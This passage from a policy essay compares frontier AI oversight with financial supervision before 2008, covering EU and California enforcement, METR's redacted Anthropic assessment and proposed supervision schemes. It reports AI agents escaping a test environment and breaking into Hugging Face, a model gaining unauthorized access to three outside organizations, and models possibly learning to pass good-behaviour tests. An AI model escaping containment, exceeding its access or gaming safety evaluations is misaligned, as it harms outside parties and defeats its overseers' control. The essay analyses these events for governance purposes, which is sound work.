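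The AI Office had legal authority but started later. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Its requests to leading developers covered security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. If the research exemption applies, the AI Office may learn what happened but be unable to impose a fine.

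### California's suit of November 16

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists two grounds for the suit, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares), neither of which is specific to AI.

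The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

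This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, a state official with a subpoena got far less than METR got by invitation. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, which may not have given OpenAI enough time to assemble records of 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The suit may produce more evidence, because a judge can order both sides to hand it over.

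Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each Californian OpenAI had misled, the total could be very large. The public nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the attackers reached only five customer datasets at one company. Bonta responds that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the wider public.

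Florida had sued OpenAI in June on different facts. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from its users, including children. Both states are using general laws to seek safety measures that no AI statute prescribes, one company at a time. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. That is a weak defence if the allegations are true, but the remedy is limited, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, whose model had entered three other organizations' systems.

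## Which of the financial mechanisms recur in frontier AI

The comparison with financial supervision in 2007 is useful only when it identifies who would need which power to deal with a particular risk. California can sue one developer at a time, much as each supervisor in 2007 dealt with its own firms, but this resemblance proves little because almost any industry with several regulators would show it.

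*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, uses case studies of the 2008 crisis and of digital finance to identify six challenges for regulators. The first column below lists them. The other two give examples from the history above and from current AI regulation.

| Challenge | Before 2008 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms know more than their supervisors | AIG gave the OTS about half the subprime figure that later emerged | Developers decide what outsiders may publish about internal models |
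| Recognizing systemic risk | Nobody added up the super-senior tranches | One model's fault can reach deployers under many regulators |
| Adapting the rules | Capital rules from 1988 rewarded banks for buying AIG's swaps | The EU amended its AI Act two years after passing it |
| Acting before practices settle | Congress confirmed existing swaps as valid in 2000 | High-risk systems already on the market can escape the EU's later duties |
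| Making rules effective | The OTS recorded faults at Washington Mutual and rarely penalized them | About 40 AI Office staff work on AI safety |
| Coordinating across borders | European supervisors relied on the OTS to supervise AIG | The EU, the United States and Britain give regulators different powers over the same model |

Paech and Cohen find that the parallels are substantial and that digital technology makes the challenges harder, because it changes faster, is opaque and crosses industries. They conclude that governments will have to spend on the scale of the financial reforms after 2008. But they cover the whole digital economy, and the challenges they describe are broad enough to apply to medicines or aviation too. The four kinds of failed authority are a stricter test, and frontier AI fits some of them better than others.

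### Models that never leave the developer

Regulators have the least authority over models that a developer uses only for its own work. Most AI rules apply when a developer offers a model to others, but developers first use their newest models in-house to write code and run experiments. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that these are often the most capable versions and among the least governed. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but they largely don't cover a tool that the developer never intends to sell.

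California is a partial exception. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not give the state a right to examine the models.

AI companies' internal use of their models falls mostly outside regulation, as credit default swaps did before the crisis, but the two gaps arose differently. Congress removed most of the authority over swaps after hearing a regulator ask about them. Legislators wrote AI rules around products, which left internal use mostly uncovered. Internal use can still harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face.

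### What METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish

Much of what the public knows about internal models comes from people the developer invited in. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

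Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied its data on benchmarks, training and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

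In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI), the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that released models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Internal data on Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. A regulator that saw only released models could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

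Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

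Even so, the access let METR correct the company in public. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic's public wording sounded more certain than its private wording.

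METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had judged that the argument in Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

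Bank examiners also keep their findings from the public, but an OCC examiner who found a danger at Citibank worked for an agency that could give the bank orders. METR has no such power, and Anthropic has declined to show a parliamentary committee what METR saw. The closest precedent is the SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks, though even that program gave the SEC some powers.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than a bank's usual case for confidentiality. Publishing research methods might speed up the progress that worries METR, whereas publishing UBS's mortgage positions would not have taught its rivals to build riskier mortgages. This is a good reason not to publish the methods, but it does little to justify refusing confidential disclosure to a public authority, which is what Byrne asked for.

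### One model behind many firms

Divided authority is easiest to see when many deployers share a fault. In a hypothetical example, 300 banks use one model, and an update makes it misstate a repayment date in one of every 2,000 conversations. Each bank has 10,000 of these conversations a week, so it gives five wrong answers, few enough to blame on confused customers. If 15 supervisors oversee 20 banks each, each supervisor could find at most 100 of the 1,500 weekly errors.

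The super-senior tranches followed the same pattern. Each firm held a modest position, and nobody calculated the total, which was large. The AI version should be easier to detect because the banks share a supplier. No single firm in 2007 could have listed everyone who had bet on mortgage CDOs, but a developer can list its direct customers. The developer cannot tell which answers were wrong, though, because only the banks know the terms of their loans.

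The OECD and the Financial Stability Board have both named AI as a possible new channel for systemic risk, according to Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*. A few firms supply the chips, cloud capacity and models, and financial institutions that rely on the same models may buy and sell at the same moment. Many of the suppliers are outside any financial regulator's jurisdiction.

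Developers can share faults too. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that works on one developer's system and then on similar systems elsewhere before any one company has finished its review. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organizations' systems. A body that received reports of both incidents could have looked for a common cause and asked other developers whether they had seen the same thing. The EU's AI Office is such a body. In the United States, oversight of AI is divided in a way much closer to how financial oversight was divided in 2007.

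### Choosing a jurisdiction, a role or a date

Chosen authority, where a company picks its own regulator, is the weakest match. Countrywide changed its regulator and kept its business, but a developer that moves abroad still falls under the EU's AI Act if it offers its model in the EU. The AI Office is also funded from the EU's budget, so it lacks the OTS's incentive to keep companies that pay it fees. Paech warns that differences between jurisdictions invite regulatory arbitrage and possibly a race to the bottom. This is plausible, since governments compete for AI investment, but it is a general warning, not a case like Countrywide's.

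Firms have more room to choose their legal role. A bank can build its own agent or buy the developer's, and a developer can keep a model in-house. A developer can also keep a model under a threshold. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside California's law but is still subject to the EU's extra duties. Any firm can also launch a high-risk system before the EU's postponed duties begin.

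In the EU, a developer cannot get lighter oversight by putting its agent business in a subsidiary, as banking groups did with their mortgage companies, because the amended AI Act treats the corporate group as a whole.

Frontier AI regulation could yet be designed in a way that allows regulator shopping. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) supports regulatory markets, in which private firms deliver regulatory services. In the version Mehta describes, the government licenses these firms, sets the required outcomes and audits the firms, which compete for developers' business. This could attract expertise that governments struggle to hire, but it would also let developers choose their regulator, as Countrywide did. The government would have to notice when a private regulator was lenient, and because catastrophes are rare, the evidence may come too late.

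### Duties that nobody has enforced yet

The Federal Reserve had general power over unfair mortgage practices for 14 years before using it to set broad standards. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers over models for only four months, so it is too early to accuse it of the same failure.

The EU's postponed duties are a different case, because legislators chose the delay and no agency is failing to use a power it already has. Paech nevertheless argues that delay always has an effect, because firms build their products and habits around the absence of a rule, and these become harder to undo each year.

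The redacted evidence about Anthropic is a better early test. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, though it is hard to enforce, and Byrne has so far only asked. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company. The AI Office's known requests concern security, outside testing and how developers monitor use, and may not cover the speed of internal research. If none of these bodies pursues the matter, they will have left existing authority unused, and a new statute would not be the remedy.

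### A measure of exposure for the whole sector

To address the part of the problem that no single inspection can solve, Mehta proposes that developers' own test teams and outside experts report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would look for patterns across companies and pass each report to specialists who had already prepared a response. In the United States, the system would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two agencies Mehta has in mind can require the reports.

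The other half of the proposal imitates bank capital rules. It multiplies three numbers to estimate how much damage an internal model could do:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 means as autonomous as the sector's most autonomous system or as widely connected as its most widely deployed one. Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a code pipeline that feeds products. The first two rows below are Mehta's, and the third adds a complication.

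| Estimate | Compute | Autonomy | Reach | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Cautious, because the developer disclosed only part of what the agent can do | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Cautious, after a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.425 | 0.25 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Mehta would apply the cautious estimate, so withholding information puts the agent in that tier, which gives the developer a reason to disclose. The agent would then need 1,000 hours of testing, with each hour weighted by the tester's independence and access. It has had 1,680 hours, but the developer's own staff did 1,200 of them, and the weighted total is only 588. It also scores too low on a test of whether its safe behaviour holds up under pressure. It would lose access to the code pipeline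 until an independent audit, and the developer could not give it more users.

All these thresholds are illustrative, and the inputs are weak. The oddest result is in the third row, where the agent drops out of the strictest tier when a competitor builds something more dangerous, although the agent itself has not changed. This happens because autonomy is measured relative to other systems. Mehta treats this moving scale as an advantage, but a regulator would probably need to keep the scale constant or lower the tier's threshold whenever the frontier moved.

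Reach is hard to know in advance. Before July 2026, a careful official might have estimated the reach of OpenAI's test agents as near zero, because they ran in a supposedly closed environment. Mehta sets a small minimum reach for powerful models for this reason, but that would still have produced a small exposure. Training compute also has a limitation, because it does not measure how many copies of a model are running, and about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other in the OpenAI incident.

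Developers would also have reason to understate their systems' risks. Mehta concedes this and points to the banks, which chose favourable assumptions for their internal risk models. Bank regulators responded by setting a floor on the results. Under the newest rules, a bank that calculates $50 billion of risk-weighted assets with its own model must count at least $72.5 billion if the standard method gives $100 billion. The AI equivalent would be a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, with auditors to check the scores. That would limit understatement, but it wouldn't show that the standard scores were right.

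### Supervising firms, clouds and buyers

Other proposals leave the measurement problem aside and ask whom the law should bind.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it could miss | Financial relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Officials who follow one developer all year and can demand its records | Faults that several developers share | OCC examiners resident at Citibank |
| Regulation by company | Duties covering everything a developer does, including internal use | Dangerous products at small firms | Consolidated supervision |
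| Duties on cloud providers | Notice of large training runs, and a way to stop them | What a model can do; developers with their own computers | Control of conduits through the banks that backed them |
| Registration of models | A confidential government record, and a duty on buyers to check it | Models used only in-house | Registration of securities with the SEC |

Continuous supervision requires many staff per firm, but the total is manageable when there are few firms. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Teams of that size for six AI developers would need 90 to 120 people, more than twice the AI Office's safety staff. Continuous supervision also has limits, as Citibank's liquidity puts showed, and officials who spend years inside one firm may come to share its assumptions. Bank supervisors now rotate staff and examine the same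 question at several firms at once, and an AI supervisor could do the same.

Continuous supervision would achieve most alongside rules that apply to the company, because a supervisor can examine only what the law allows. Such rules would cover internal models and would most directly address the missing authority described above. METR has shown that outsiders can assess several companies on the same questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence about whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control.

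Company rules usually apply only above a certain size, but size can be a poor guide to risk. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in 2023, were too small for the strictest American supervision. Likewise, a small firm could put a large developer's model into critical infrastructure.

Duties on cloud providers would rely on them to monitor their customers. A provider can see that a customer has rented an enormous amount of computing power and can cut the customer off, but it generally cannot tell whether the resulting model is dangerous. Google both develops models and runs a cloud, so it would be monitoring itself. These duties would work best against unknown developers and worst against the biggest ones.

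Registration answers the problem of divided authority better. Under Hadfield's plan, developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, data, tests and known risks, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. If officials found a serious danger, they could stop the model's use across the economy by suspending its registration. Suspension could itself do great harm, because hospitals and banks that relied on the model would all lose it at once. Regulators might therefore hesitate to suspend a registration, much as officials hesitated to let large banks fail.

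### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital, which both measures how much the bank can lose and absorbs the loss. A thousand hours of testing absorb none of the loss when a model misbehaves, and Mehta's exposure figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ weighted operations cannot be converted into dollars or injuries.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Financial firms could measure losses in money, yet models at AIG and Citigroup still wrongly put the risk of super-senior tranches close to zero. A wrong risk estimate for AI could give false assurance and do the same damage that the AAA ratings did,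 a danger Mehta acknowledges.

Paech also argues that financial supervisors could agree on stability as a goal after 2008, whereas digital regulators pursue privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, which conflict. This applies more to the digital economy than to frontier AI, because California's law and the EU's rules for the most capable models both aim to prevent large-scale harm, which is at least a start on a common objective. Financial regulators also lacked a common objective until after the crisis.

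The small number of frontier AI developers is partly an advantage for regulators. American regulators had nearly 8,000 banks to supervise in 2007, while perhaps half a dozen American companies work at the frontier of AI. So few firms are easy to compare, but suspending one may remove a large part of the country's AI capacity. Open models weaken the advantage, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

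Trouble also spreads differently in AI than in finance, through shared models, copied attack methods, stolen models and agents that act on other firms' systems. The panic that made the damage worse in finance is mostly absent, because a company that uses a faulty model, unlike a lender in a bank run, gains little from being first to drop it. But trouble can spread faster than a run, since one update reaches every customer at once. A repair can travel just as quickly, which was not possible for a CDO.

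Frontier AI, however, has no equivalent of emergency lending. The Federal Reserve could replace the money that frightened lenders withdrew, but as Mehta notes, no institution could undo the spread of a system that had escaped control. This strengthens the case for acting early. It also makes the financial record a worse guide, because late rescue was possible in those crises.

### The case for regulators that overlap

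A single AI regulator might avoid the dangers of divided authority, but the argument against it is that any mistaken view it held would apply to every firm at once. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. With one agency, it is 30 percent.

Finance offers some support for having more than one regulator, since the CFTC raised questions about swaps and the FDIC applied pressure over Washington Mutual. In AI, California and the AI Office have both investigated OpenAI under different laws and with different tools, so one may find what the other does not. Mehta adds a reason that has more to do with abuse of power than with error. A coordinator with great power over developers could spy on them, punish those that displeased the government or demand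 hidden access to their models, and a second authority or a court makes that harder.

But this arithmetic assumes that the agencies err independently. Before 2008, many supervisors trusted the same credit ratings, so their judgements failed together. AI regulators may likewise rely on the same company reports, the same benchmarks and a few evaluators such as METR. If one misleading document reaches all three agencies, the chance that they all miss the problem returns to near 30 percent. Each agency may also be less careful because the others are looking. The OTS, for example, did not follow up Texas's warning about AIG.

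An organization chart may not show whether regulators overlap or divide a risk between them. They overlap when each can examine the whole risk and act on it. The supervisors of 2007 mostly could not, because each oversaw only part of it. In AI, three agencies that can each demand a developer's internal test results provide a backup. There is no such backup if one agency oversees the developer, another the cloud provider and a third the bank, unless somebody has the duty to combine their findings.

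The body with that duty need not be the only one that can enforce rules. Member agencies of the council that Congress created in 2010 keep their own powers, and national supervisors apply the standards that the Basel Committee sets. Either could be a model for AI, with several authorities able to act and one of them required to add up the risks. Such mandates can be fragile, though. Mehta observes that the American council tightened its approach to designating risky non-bank firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of it in 2026, with no new crisis in between to show which approach was right.
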